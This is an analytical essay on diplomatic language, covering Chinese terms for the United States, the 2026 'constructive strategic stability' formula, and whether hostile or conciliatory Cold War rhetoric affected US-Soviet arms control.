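After the defence strategy appeared, a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, which is attached to China's foreign ministry, wrote that the softer rhetoric offered "potential room for improving the atmosphere", but did not say that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China. Lin and Hart warned that Beijing had its own reasons to promote the idea of a reset, since an American government that believed in one might overlook Chinese pressure on US allies.

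## How Chinese officials describe the United States

Chinese scholars doubted that a milder American phrase meant a milder American policy. They judged the phrase against their own political vocabulary, in which "enemy" has a special place. In *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions Among the People*, Mao (1957) divided a society's conflicts, which Marxists call "contradictions", into those between the people and the enemy and those among the people themselves.

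Mao's speech prescribed different treatment for disputes among the people and for enemies. The state should settle disputes among the people by discussion, criticism and persuasion. Against enemies it should use what he called dictatorship, which included arrest and the loss of the right to vote and speak. If a factory worker complained that officials were arrogant, they would argue with him at a meeting if the party counted him among the people, but he could go to prison if it counted him as an enemy. Within weeks of the speech's publication in June 1957, the party was labelling its critics "rightists", and hundreds of thousands of them lost their jobs or their liberty.

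Mao was writing mainly about Chinese society, but he extended the category to foreign states, saying the dictatorship also had to protect China from subversion and aggression by "external enemies". He didn't think the category was permanent. He wrote that every group that resisted the Japanese invasion had belonged to the people, while in the civil war that followed the enemies were American imperialists and their Chinese allies. A conflict among the people could also become a conflict with the enemy, or the reverse, depending on how well the party handled it. Mao met Nixon in Beijing fifteen years after the speech, and the two joked together.

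The 1957 speech helps explain why China's leaders, in their set phrases for relations with Washington since 2012, have avoided calling the United States an enemy, even while accusing it of trying to hold China down. It would be hard to show, though, that Chinese diplomats today have the speech in mind when they choose their words.

### Five terms that translate badly

| Chinese term | Literal sense | Usual English | The difficulty |
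|---|---|---|---|
| *Diren* (敌人) | Hostile person | Enemy | Carries Mao's political meaning as well as the ordinary one |
| *Duishou* (对手) | Opposing hand | Opponent, rival or adversary | One Chinese word covers English words that Americans treat as far apart |
| *Jingzheng duishou* (竞争对手) | Competing opponent | Competitor | Sounds closer to "adversary" than the English does |
| *Didui shili* (敌对势力) | Hostile forces | Hostile forces | Usually names no country |
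| *Douzheng* (斗争) | Struggle | Struggle or fight | Covers anything from criticism to combat |

*Duishou* causes the most trouble in translation. In San Francisco in November 2023, Xi Jinping asked whether China and the United States were *duishou* or partners, and his translators wrote "adversaries, or partners". Five months later he told Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, that the two countries should be partners rather than *duishou*, which the official English translation gave as "rivals". An English reader could conclude that Xi had softened his language, although he used the same word both times.

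Chinese writers normally translate the Pentagon's "strategic competitor" as *jingzheng duishou*, and they commonly use *duishou* for the "foreign adversary" of American law. The distinction between "competitor" and "adversary" that Yu and Doshi care about is therefore much less clear in Chinese, which may be one reason Beijing objected so strongly to a word that Biden's officials considered moderate. *Duishou* can also be a compliment, as in a Chinese idiom for meeting one's match at chess.

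The phrase "hostile forces" lets Chinese officials refer to enemies without naming them. The preamble to China's constitution calls on the people to struggle against forces at home and abroad that are hostile to the socialist system. A security official can therefore treat some foreign activity as the work of an enemy while a diplomat calls the government behind it a partner. The phrase "potential adversaries" in the White House's August 2026 science strategy gave American officials similar latitude.

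The translation "struggle" makes the Chinese word *douzheng* sound more warlike than it is. In 1940 Mao applied the word to the Kuomintang, the rival party that was then his ally against Japan, writing that unity would live if sought through struggle and perish if sought through yielding. In 1957 he listed "criticism or struggle" among the ways to resolve disputes among the people, so the word doesn't imply an enemy. In 2022 the Chinese Communist Party added a call for a "fighting spirit" to its constitution, using *douzheng* for "fighting".

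### From "great-power relations" to "containment"

The Communist Party communicates its leaders' priorities through set phrases called *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word. Clarke (2026), an Australian specialist on Chinese foreign policy, describes them as indicators of shifts in ideology and policy. Someone senior has usually approved a new *tifa* for the United States, whereas an American president can improvise a new description of China at a rally.

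Xi Jinping proposed a "new type of great-power relations" in 2012, while vice-president, and pressed it on Barack Obama at their California summit in June 2013. It called for no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. Chinese translators came to prefer "major-country relations", which sounds less like nineteenth-century powers dividing up the world.

The Obama administration initially accepted Beijing's phrase "new model" but later dropped it. On 20 November 2013 Susan Rice, the national security adviser, said that Washington wanted to "operationalize" the new model. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea that included islands administered by Japan, so Rice's acceptance of Beijing's wording evidently did not lead to restraint over the islands. American officials then gradually stopped using the phrase, partly because they feared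 that "mutual respect" would commit them to China's position on Taiwan. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* credits the administration with rejecting the phrase as vague and easy to manipulate.

Biden's officials later offered their own formula, responsible competition with "guardrails", meaning channels and rules to keep disputes from becoming a war. Beijing refused to let competition define the relationship, objecting that the word presented containment as a fair contest. On 6 March 2023 Xi told a group of business delegates that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He had usually left it to subordinates to attack the United States by name. The next day Qin Gang, the foreign minister, compared Washington to a runner in an Olympic race who tries to trip the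 other athlete. Yu used the same comparison to make much the same accusation against Beijing.

The timing offers little evidence that Xi's words damaged cooperation. Relations were already bad when he spoke, five months after the chip controls and a month after Blinken postponed his trip over the balloon. Xi received Blinken in June and agreed in November to restore military talks, without withdrawing the charge. But in his San Francisco speech that month, he endorsed the view that labels do harm, warning that if one side saw the other as its primary competitor, misguided policies would follow.

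### The formula of May 2026

Xi announced the current *tifa* on 14 May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. The account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), gives the full phrase as "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and presents it as guidance for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained its four elements the next day in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

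| Official English | Other English versions | Wang's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay | "Based primarily on cooperation" | Neither economy can cut the other out |
| Healthy stability with competition within proper limits | "Moderate" or "measured" competition | Competition happens, but should not be zero-sum or define the relationship |
| Constant stability with manageable differences | "Normal stability" | Policy should be continuous, not "like a roller coaster" |
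| Lasting stability with expectable peace | "Enduring stability with promises of peace" | Each side must respect the other's political system, "core interests" and right to development |

Clarke and Daily Sabah's *US reaction subdued after China lauds 'new positioning' in ties* give the alternative versions. "Moderate competition" could mean competing gently, whereas "competition within proper limits" leaves open who sets the limits. Wang answered that the "bottom line" included respect for core interests, a term Beijing applies above all to Taiwan.

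The formula does give competition an official but subordinate place. Clarke sees this as a reversal, because Washington was the side that asked for guardrails in the Biden years. He argues that Chinese leaders still think the United States is declining but now expect it to compensate with force and threats, so they want limits of their own. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, explained the competition element by contrasting a boxing match with a track meet. It also wrote that the two countries should be partners rather than *duishou*, according to *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* in Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates the paper.

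The phrase "constructive strategic stability" had appeared in public the day before Xi used it. On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published a paper proposing it as the way forward, Shi reported in the South China Morning Post article *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*. CICIR is a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, and it advises the party's top foreign-policy body. CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), translated by Sinocism, argues that relations had entered a new phase of "strategic stalemate" and that the two countries urgently needed a correct way of getting along.

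In *Lost in Translation*, Garcia (2026), a professor at the US Army War College, thinks the word "stalemate" reveals the strategy behind the friendly phrase. In 1938 lectures on the war against Japan, Mao said that a weaker power defeats a stronger one in three phases: a defensive, a stalemate in which it builds up its strength, and a counteroffensive. CICIR describes the present as a stalemate that has deepened since Trump's first term, and unification with Taiwan as inevitable. Garcia also found that the English version of the CICIR paper softens the Chinese, translating "seeking cooperation through struggle" in a way that makes struggle "a tool for cooperation and stability". A Chinese official would recognise the original wording as Mao's 1940 advice about the Kuomintang and understand that Beijing had won cooperation by resisting.

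Garcia makes a good case that the paper's terms were chosen with Mao in mind. He is less convincing on how much "strategic stalemate" matters to Xi. The foreign ministry has not repeated the term, and Garcia takes this as a sign that it belongs to the security services' internal analysis. But CICIR published the paper in two languages on the morning of a summit, so the paper can hardly have been for internal use only. Garcia thinks China's wish for stability is probably genuine.

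Other Chinese writers agree that resistance came first. Tracking People's Daily's *Gao Fei on Building a China-US Relationship of Constructive Strategic Stability* reports that Gao Fei, who heads the China Foreign Affairs University, attributes the dialogue to Beijing's success in showing Washington that containment does not work. In these writers' account, the vocabulary changed after the balance of power did, as the interests view would also predict.

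### One phrase, two meanings

On the day of the talks, the White House reported a "good" meeting and didn't mention Taiwan. Three days later, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), it adopted the phrase "strategic stability" and added that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", but did not define the term further. The rest of the fact sheet is mostly about commerce: 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028, and two new boards to manage trade and investment.

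Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. In Washington, she writes, "strategic stability" often means reducing risk between rival powers. Beijing also uses the term to ask the United States to respect China's core interests and stop defining relations mainly as strategic competition.

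The term "strategic stability" originally concerned nuclear weapons. American and Soviet planners called their relationship stable when neither side could gain by striking first. Chinese officials still use the term in that sense when it suits them. On 20 May, six days after the summit, Xi and Vladimir Putin called Trump's planned missile shield "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Antiwar.com's *Putin and Xi Say Trump's Plan for 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense System*. Chinese officials can thus cite the shared phrase against American tariffs, arms sales or missile defences, whereas the White House has tied it mainly to trade.

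The two readings differ most on Taiwan. Xi called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The next day Wang told reporters of an "impression" that Washington did not accept Taiwan moving towards independence, a claim he could make without US agreement. The White House left Taiwan out of the fact sheet it published two days later.

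The argument since then has been over whether American officials should say that the United States opposes Taiwan's independence, as Beijing wants, or that it "does not support" it, as they traditionally have. In September China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported Xi's hope that Washington would "adhere to the correct position of opposing" independence, as though it already held that position. In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump said that the United States "does not support" independence. If the state news agency's account is right, Beijing recovered a reassurance that the 2025 American strategy had dropped, but it still had not obtained the stronger wording after six months of shared vocabulary.

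Beijing has also adopted some of Washington's wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". "Fairness" and "reciprocity" come from the White House's May version. "Respect" is Beijing's term and, given Wang's explanation in May, probably includes respect for China's core interests. The title of the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses only "fair" and "reciprocal".

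### Whether Washington should have accepted the phrase

Critics think that repeating Beijing's slogan gives Beijing a standard for condemning American conduct. The ChinaFile essay predicts that Chinese media will call any unwelcome American act "destabilizing" and therefore a breach of a consensus that never existed. It translates the slogan as "don't annoy us". It adds that the party justifies censorship and imprisonment at home as "stability maintenance", so Chinese listeners may be surprised to hear an American president promoting stability. Clarke expects Beijing to regard Trump's acceptance of the wording as a victory even if Washington never accepts the content.

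After the 1997 summit, a Chinese delegation came to the United States to find out what "constructive strategic partnership" meant. According to a ChinaFile essay by an interpreter for the delegation, the delegates spent a week in Washington, New York and Disney World and left without an answer, and the slogan "soon died of sheer meaninglessness". The essay uses this story to argue against bothering with slogans. But the slogan died too quickly to constrain anyone much, and the essay acknowledges that Trump is not known for letting past pledges restrain him.

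Those who welcome the phrase think it helps two governments that distrust each other interpret disputes. Hong (2026), who directs the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, reads it in *Xi-Trump summit* as a framework for regulated coexistence between rivals, with which later actions over Taiwan, export controls or sanctions could be compared. If Washington tightened a chip rule, for example, American officials could at least argue that the rule falls within competition's "proper limits", and Chinese officials who want calm could quote the phrase to colleagues who don't. Without an agreed description of the relationship, Beijing would have only its own suspicions to explain the rule. Hong adds that a phrase in a readout does not create a durable framework by itself.

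In *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ma (2026) argues that Trump's acceptance of the phrase probably encouraged Xi to accept an invitation to Washington on the spot. Beijing likes to agree on a framework before it bargains over details. Xi visited in September. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* calls the agreement on the phrase "notable and promising" but cautions that Beijing will wait to see whether American actions undermine it.

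Some of the disagreement over the phrase depends on who proposed it, and Chinese accounts differ. Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, a commentary by a leading America specialist at Fudan University, says that Washington suggested "strategic stability" while preparing the visit and that Beijing added "constructive". If so, Trump's only concession on the wording was to accept that addition. *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026), a notice from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says instead that Xi proposed the phrase and Trump endorsed it. Wu's version is more interesting because Chinese institutions have an obvious reason to give Xi the credit, but he gives no source for it. Wu also reports that Trump, in his banquet toast, called the two countries partners, not competitors.

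The critics are right that Beijing gave the phrase most of its content. Their prediction that it would constrain Washington has less support so far, because Trump has kept to the older American wording on Taiwan, where the constraint would matter most.

### Whether Chinese conduct changed as well

China's most valuable concession was to suspend its October 2025 rare earth controls for a year. It did so after the Busan truce, six months before the new language of "constructive strategic stability". When the year ran out, after two more summits and much warm language, Beijing extended the suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Exporters must still follow the narrower licensing rules that Beijing introduced for seven of the metals in April 2025, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January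 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift.

| Subject | Before the May summit | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider rare-earth controls | Suspended for one year from November 2025 | Suspended for two more months |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended for one year from November 2025 | Suspended for two more months; sales to military users still banned |
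| Military contacts | Working again since late 2023 | Agreement in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" |
| Trade and investment | Rounds of talks between the two economic teams | A Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion |
| Drug enforcement | Cooperation under the Busan truce | Joint cases and dozens of arrests |

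Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), which reports the details on gallium and the other metals, quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension lasts only two months, so China can also threaten to restore the controls soon. Liu notes that Beijing's main readout in May did not mention rare earths, although the White House announced that China would address American shortages.

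The boards are the clearest new form of cooperation. Liu thinks they matter more than the purchases, which China can delay or quietly revise, because they give the two governments a regular place to bargain. She also notes that the Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips and export controls. The timing doesn't suggest that the phrase produced the boards, since Xi said the two economic teams had finished their work the day before he announced the phrase. The negotiators and the officials who drafted the phrase served the same leaders, who both wanted a calmer year.

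Both countries had practical reasons to cooperate. Semafor lists China's debt, youth unemployment and property slump, and Trump's urgent need to break Beijing's hold over rare earths, which could halt American factories. These pressures existed before the phrase and would explain the boards and the truce without it.

The language might help most with military contact, because a promise to keep talking is easy to make and Xi himself had asked in May for better use of military channels. The memorandum is still only a promise. Xinhua's account of the November meeting does not mention it, though the two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, and the United States, China and Russia agreed to talk about nuclear risk. Sun and Zhang (2026), of Tsinghua and Peking universities, argue in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* that the idea will become solid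 only if the two governments improve crisis management and keep producing practical results. The next deadlines are 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the wider rare-earth controls lapses, and 27 January, when the suspension of the ban on gallium and the other metals lapses.

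## Whether hostile language stopped Cold War arms control

American and Chinese leaders have shared a description of their relationship only since May 2026, so it is too early to see much effect. The Cold War record is longer. Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union reached several nuclear agreements, while American presidents' language went from conciliatory to scathing and back. Archives have since released many of the letters and minutes behind the speeches, which makes it easier to tell whether the language or the cooperation changed first.

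### 1963: Kennedy's speech and the test ban

John F. Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union in *Towards a Strategy of Peace*, his 10 June commencement speech at American University in Washington. He said that however evil a government or social system was, nobody should think its people "lacking in virtue", praised Soviet science and recalled what the country had suffered in the Second World War. But he also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and said that the Communist drive to impose its system on others was the main cause of world tension. He spoke much more warmly about the Soviet people than about their government. He did not ask Americans to trust Moscow. He said that even the most hostile nations would keep treaties that served their own interests, as Schelling and Halperin had argued two years earlier.

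Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up an emergency hotline. On 25 July American, Soviet and British negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Someone who knew only these dates would probably credit the speech for the treaty, which was initialled 45 days after it, following eight years of failed talks.

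Earlier events make the speech look less important. In October 1962 the Soviet attempt to base nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war. On 19 December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that it was time to "put an end once and for all to nuclear tests", as quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech*. He argued that with the Cuban crisis over, the two leaders could settle the far simpler question of testing. Kennedy gave his conciliatory speech almost six months later.

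In the meantime, a dispute over inspections held up a treaty. American scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev feared that they would spy. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) tried to clear up a misunderstanding about the number of inspections allowed each year. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had offered to accept two to four. The negotiator said that he had mentioned only eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

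The hotline also came out of the missile crisis, when urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. Moscow accepted the American proposal for a direct link in April 1963, two months before the speech. In the speech, Kennedy also announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. Khrushchev had therefore agreed to negotiate before Kennedy said anything conciliatory in public.

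The speech might still explain one important step, Khrushchev's acceptance of a ban that left out underground tests. He announced it in East Berlin on 2 July, three weeks after Kennedy spoke. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, so such a ban needed no inspectors. Moscow had refused a similar Western offer in August 1962. But Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and a Chinese delegation left Moscow on 20 July after failing to settle the dispute. An agreement with the West mattered more to him as his hopes of repairing relations with Beijing faded.

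The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that on 26 July Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, who had led the American negotiators, that it was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt". This is good evidence that he noticed and liked the language, but weaker evidence that it changed his policy, because he was flattering the negotiator the day after they had finished the treaty, and in the same conversation he urged Kennedy to go further.

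Kennedy also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He gave up fairly little, since the last American series of atmospheric tests had ended in November 1962 and he could order another if Moscow resumed. But Khrushchev could check whether Kennedy kept the promise, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the words around it.

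The speech carried some political risk, which made it a little more credible than a statement that risked nothing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, Kennedy and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, hid its contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment because they feared officials would try to stop it. The Columbus Dispatch called the speech an "appeasement cue".

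The case mostly fits the third-cause pattern, because the missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to reduce the danger and gave Kennedy a reason to change his language. His speech may well have made the last six weeks of bargaining easier, but the bargaining was already under way.

### 1972–80: agreement on missiles and disagreement about détente

In the second case, officials used friendlier language but the outcome was worse. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson was about to announce talks with Moscow on limiting long-range nuclear weapons when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 under Richard Nixon and continued while American troops fought a Soviet ally in Vietnam. Moscow did not cancel the summit planned for May 1972, even after Nixon decided to mine North Vietnam's harbours that month.

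Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements, SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Three days later they signed a declaration on their countries' overall relationship. The American Presidency Project's *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"* (1972) commits both countries to "peaceful coexistence" and says that differences in ideology need not prevent normal relations, but that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense are inconsistent with avoiding confrontation. The leaders therefore agreed on weapons before they signed this warm description of relations.

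They had not agreed on what the description meant. Arbatov (1973), the director of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, welcomed the declaration in *On Soviet-American Relations*, an article in the Soviet party journal *Kommunist*. He remarked that many Americans had until recently called peaceful coexistence an "insidious invention" of the Communists. He thought the two countries shared interests in preventing nuclear war, limiting the arms race, and expanding trade and scientific work. But he wrote that however successful détente was, relations with capitalist countries would remain "relations of struggle" in the historical sense. A Soviet reader would not have concluded from this that Moscow meant to stop supporting revolutions.

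In *The End of Détente and the Reformulation of American Strategy*, Matlock, a diplomat who became Ronald Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, traces much of the later anger over détente to the two sides' different understandings of it. He writes that Soviet leaders took it to mean control of the arms race and little else. They did not think it covered ideology, human rights in the Soviet Union, or Soviet help for left-wing movements abroad. Most Americans thought it meant an easing of tension everywhere, so when Soviet arms and Soviet-financed Cuban troops appeared in Africa, Americans saw a breach of the promise not to seek unilateral advantage.

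The war in Angola brought the disagreement into the open. After the country became independent from Portugal in 1975, three movements fought for control, one backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba and the others by the United States and other countries. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, said the conflict was straining détente, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on one of his speeches. In February 1976 Brezhnev told a Communist Party congress that détente concerned relations between states and could not alter the class struggle. Papers Past's *Brezhnev in buoyant mood*, a press report of the speech, says he called Angola a victim of South African and "imperialist" intervention but did not directly mention Soviet and Cuban military aid.

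On 1 March 1976, Gerald Ford said he would no longer use the word "détente". Early that year he had told an interviewer that it would be "very unwise" for any president to abandon the policy (American Presidency Project). His press secretary, Ron Nessen, told reporters on 2 March that the change had nothing to do with the policy. Nessen said Ford thought the word was confusing and had complained about it in a speech the previous August (White House, 1976).

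Nessen also cited a Harris poll of 1,394 adults in which 62 percent favoured efforts to find areas of agreement with Russia and China. He said he had heard that support fell in other polls when the question contained the word "détente". He denied any link to the Republican primaries, where Reagan was attacking Ford's Soviet policy, but reporters were unconvinced. Whatever Ford's reason, this is close to an experiment in changing the label without changing the policy.

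Some cooperation continued after Ford stopped using the word "détente". On 28 May 1976, less than three months later, he signed a treaty with Brezhnev limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The treaty allowed American observers at some Soviet explosions, though it did not take effect until 1990. The larger negotiation, SALT II, made little progress that year. The two sides had already been deadlocked for months over how to count American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, so Ford's choice of words cannot have caused the deadlock. The primary campaign that encouraged him to drop the word probably also made him reluctant to compromise.

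Jimmy Carter began with milder language than Ford's. In 1977 he said at the University of Notre Dame that Americans were now free of an "inordinate fear of communism". He and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, but the treaty soon ran into trouble in the Senate, where some senators doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. An uproar that summer over a Soviet army brigade in Cuba added to the treaty's trouble, although the brigade had been there for years without American objection. Moscow thought that the Carter administration had staged the uproar to kill the treaty.

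Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of SALT II. He also restricted trade, closed a small consulate in Kiev, called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and let a cultural exchange agreement expire. Matlock reports that two senior Soviet officials later wrote that the invasion was a grave mistake but that the Senate would probably have rejected SALT II anyway. They had some reason to play down the damage the invasion did, but their view is plausible because the treaty was already in trouble before December.

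The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan clearly caused both the harsher language and the end of most cooperation. Even so, both governments went on broadly observing the limits in SALT II without ratifying it. Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, and as president he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, but he kept roughly within the treaty's limits until late November 1986. He abandoned them a month after a summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, when relations were better than they had been for years.

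These years give some support to the view that labels affect cooperation. Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement containing a phrase that each government defined for itself, and Americans felt cheated when Moscow acted on its own definition. Yan Xuetong later described a similar pattern in US-China relations. The phrase may have made the disappointment worse, but Washington would surely have objected to Cuban troops in Angola even without it.

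### 1983–88: the "evil empire" and the missile treaty

Reagan is the hardest test for the label view because he used the most hostile language of any president in these cases and signed the most ambitious of the treaties. At his first press conference, in January 1981, he said that Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat" to advance world revolution, but he also said that he wanted to negotiate cuts in the number of nuclear weapons. Matlock complains that journalists repeated the first remark for years and mostly ignored the second.

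Reagan's private instructions combined pressure with negotiation. On 17 January 1983 he signed NSDD-75, a secret directive on policy toward the Soviet Union. It called for resisting Soviet expansion abroad, putting pressure on the Soviet system from within, and negotiating to settle disagreements "on the basis of strict reciprocity". Seven weeks later, on 8 March, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians in Florida. On 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, a research programme for a missile shield.

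During those weeks, the two governments were also negotiating over seven Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow for almost five years because the Soviet government would not let them emigrate. Reagan raised their case with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February. According to the reference work American Foreign Relations, Moscow hinted on 28 February that they could eventually leave the country if they first went home. After the "evil empire" speech, Reagan approved a reply to Dobrynin, and between April and July the Soviet government let the Pentecostals and members of their families leave. Dobrynin kept asking the Americans to say as little as possible about the case in public, and Reagan complied. Public insults did not stop this private deal, although it involved only a handful of people and required little of Moscow.

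Arms control went worse. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could reach targets across Europe, had begun in November 1981. Moscow had been deploying a new INF missile, the SS-20, and NATO planned to deploy American missiles in response. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Reagan called it an "act of barbarism" but refused to cancel the negotiations. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles, and two days later Moscow announced that its negotiators would not return, as the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had threatened. The missiles explain the walkout much better than a speech given eight months earlier.

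The speech may also have done harm by adding to Soviet fears of a surprise attack. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, write that Reagan's rhetoric infuriated Moscow. In November 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, warned that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for such an attack. SDI, the new missiles and the KGB's own assumptions could also have contributed to that fear. Matlock argues that Afghanistan, Poland and the SS-20s would have kept tension much the same even if Reagan had been more restrained. Matlock was defending a president he had worked for, but he admits that Reagan's frankness reinforced the Soviet belief that Reagan would be a difficult negotiating partner.

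Reagan took a softer tone in a speech on 16 January 1984, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding that they had much in common. A draft in the Reagan Library's *Speech-US-Soviet Relations* (1984) quoted Kennedy's 1963 speech. Like Kennedy, Reagan separated the Soviet people from their government, but he had less success. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech reports that the Soviet news agency, TASS, dismissed it as propaganda. Reagan wrote in his diary that he and his staff had meant it to counter Soviet claims that he was insincere about peace, so TASS was partly right. Nuclear negotiators did not meet again until 1985.

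The political scientist Beth Fischer made this speech the centre of her book *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She argued that Reagan had turned away from confrontation by January 1984 because he had come to fear an accidental nuclear war. She pointed to the airliner, to Able Archer and to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he cannot explain a change that came 14 months earlier. Hunt and Reynolds partly agree, writing that Reagan's shock at the Soviet reaction to Able Archer prompted the speech.

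But "reversal" overstates the change. NSDD-75 had made negotiation an aim a year before, and Reagan had talked privately with Dobrynin and approved the dealings over the Pentecostals. Matlock, who drafted much of the January speech, insists that Reagan left office with the same strategy he had when he entered it. Reagan's public language changed more than his policy did, and the new language alone brought no agreement. In January 1985, however, Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded the Soviet government to reopen arms talks. Konstantin Chernenko, who was dying, still led the Soviet Union, so Gorbachev's leadership does not explain the return to talks.

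In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union rejected this "zero option" as one-sided. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was based largely on the same idea. The American offer had changed much less than the Soviet response, whose changes can be traced almost month by month.

| Date | Gorbachev's position on intermediate-range missiles |
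|---|---|
| October 1986 | At the Reykjavik summit he offers to remove them from Europe, but only if Reagan confines SDI research to laboratories |
| February 1987 | The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, agrees to negotiate on them separately from SDI |
| April 1987 | He accepts removing them from Asia as well as Europe |
| July 1987 | The Politburo agrees to give up shorter-range missiles in both regions too |

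Hunt and Reynolds attribute these decisions mainly to Gorbachev's plans at home. The Soviet Union was spending perhaps 20 or 30 percent of its output on its armed forces, and Gorbachev warned his advisers in 1986 that it would lose another arms race. His adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev also saw that Reagan had been weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal, in which US officials had secretly sold arms to Iran, and by the Republicans' loss of the Senate. Reagan needed a success abroad. "We have no choice", Gorbachev told the Politburo, lamenting how hard it was to do business with the United States.

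Reagan's opinion of the Soviet system stayed much the same during the bargaining. In May 1987 he assured William Buckley, a conservative friend, that he still believed he was dealing with an evil empire. On 12 June he called on Gorbachev to tear down the Berlin Wall in a speech in front of it, and on the same day NATO approved the terms that Shultz had brought back from Moscow. The two leaders signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors visit their bases.

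The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. Four days later, in Red Square, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. He said he had been talking about "another time, another era". Gorbachev had asked him through an intermediary in March to say something similar, which suggests that the phrase still bothered him. But Reagan withdrew it only after the treaty had been signed and approved, so withdrawing it cannot have helped to achieve either.

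In his first weeks in power, Gorbachev also complained in a letter to Reagan that trust would not grow if one spoke "in two languages", one in private and another for the public. At Reykjavik he fumed about the "evil empire" remark again. If the hostile label did any harm, it was probably by making Soviet leaders less patient and more suspicious, which may have delayed an agreement. It is hard to say by how much, because three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and neither Andropov nor Chernenko was well enough to carry through a major policy change.

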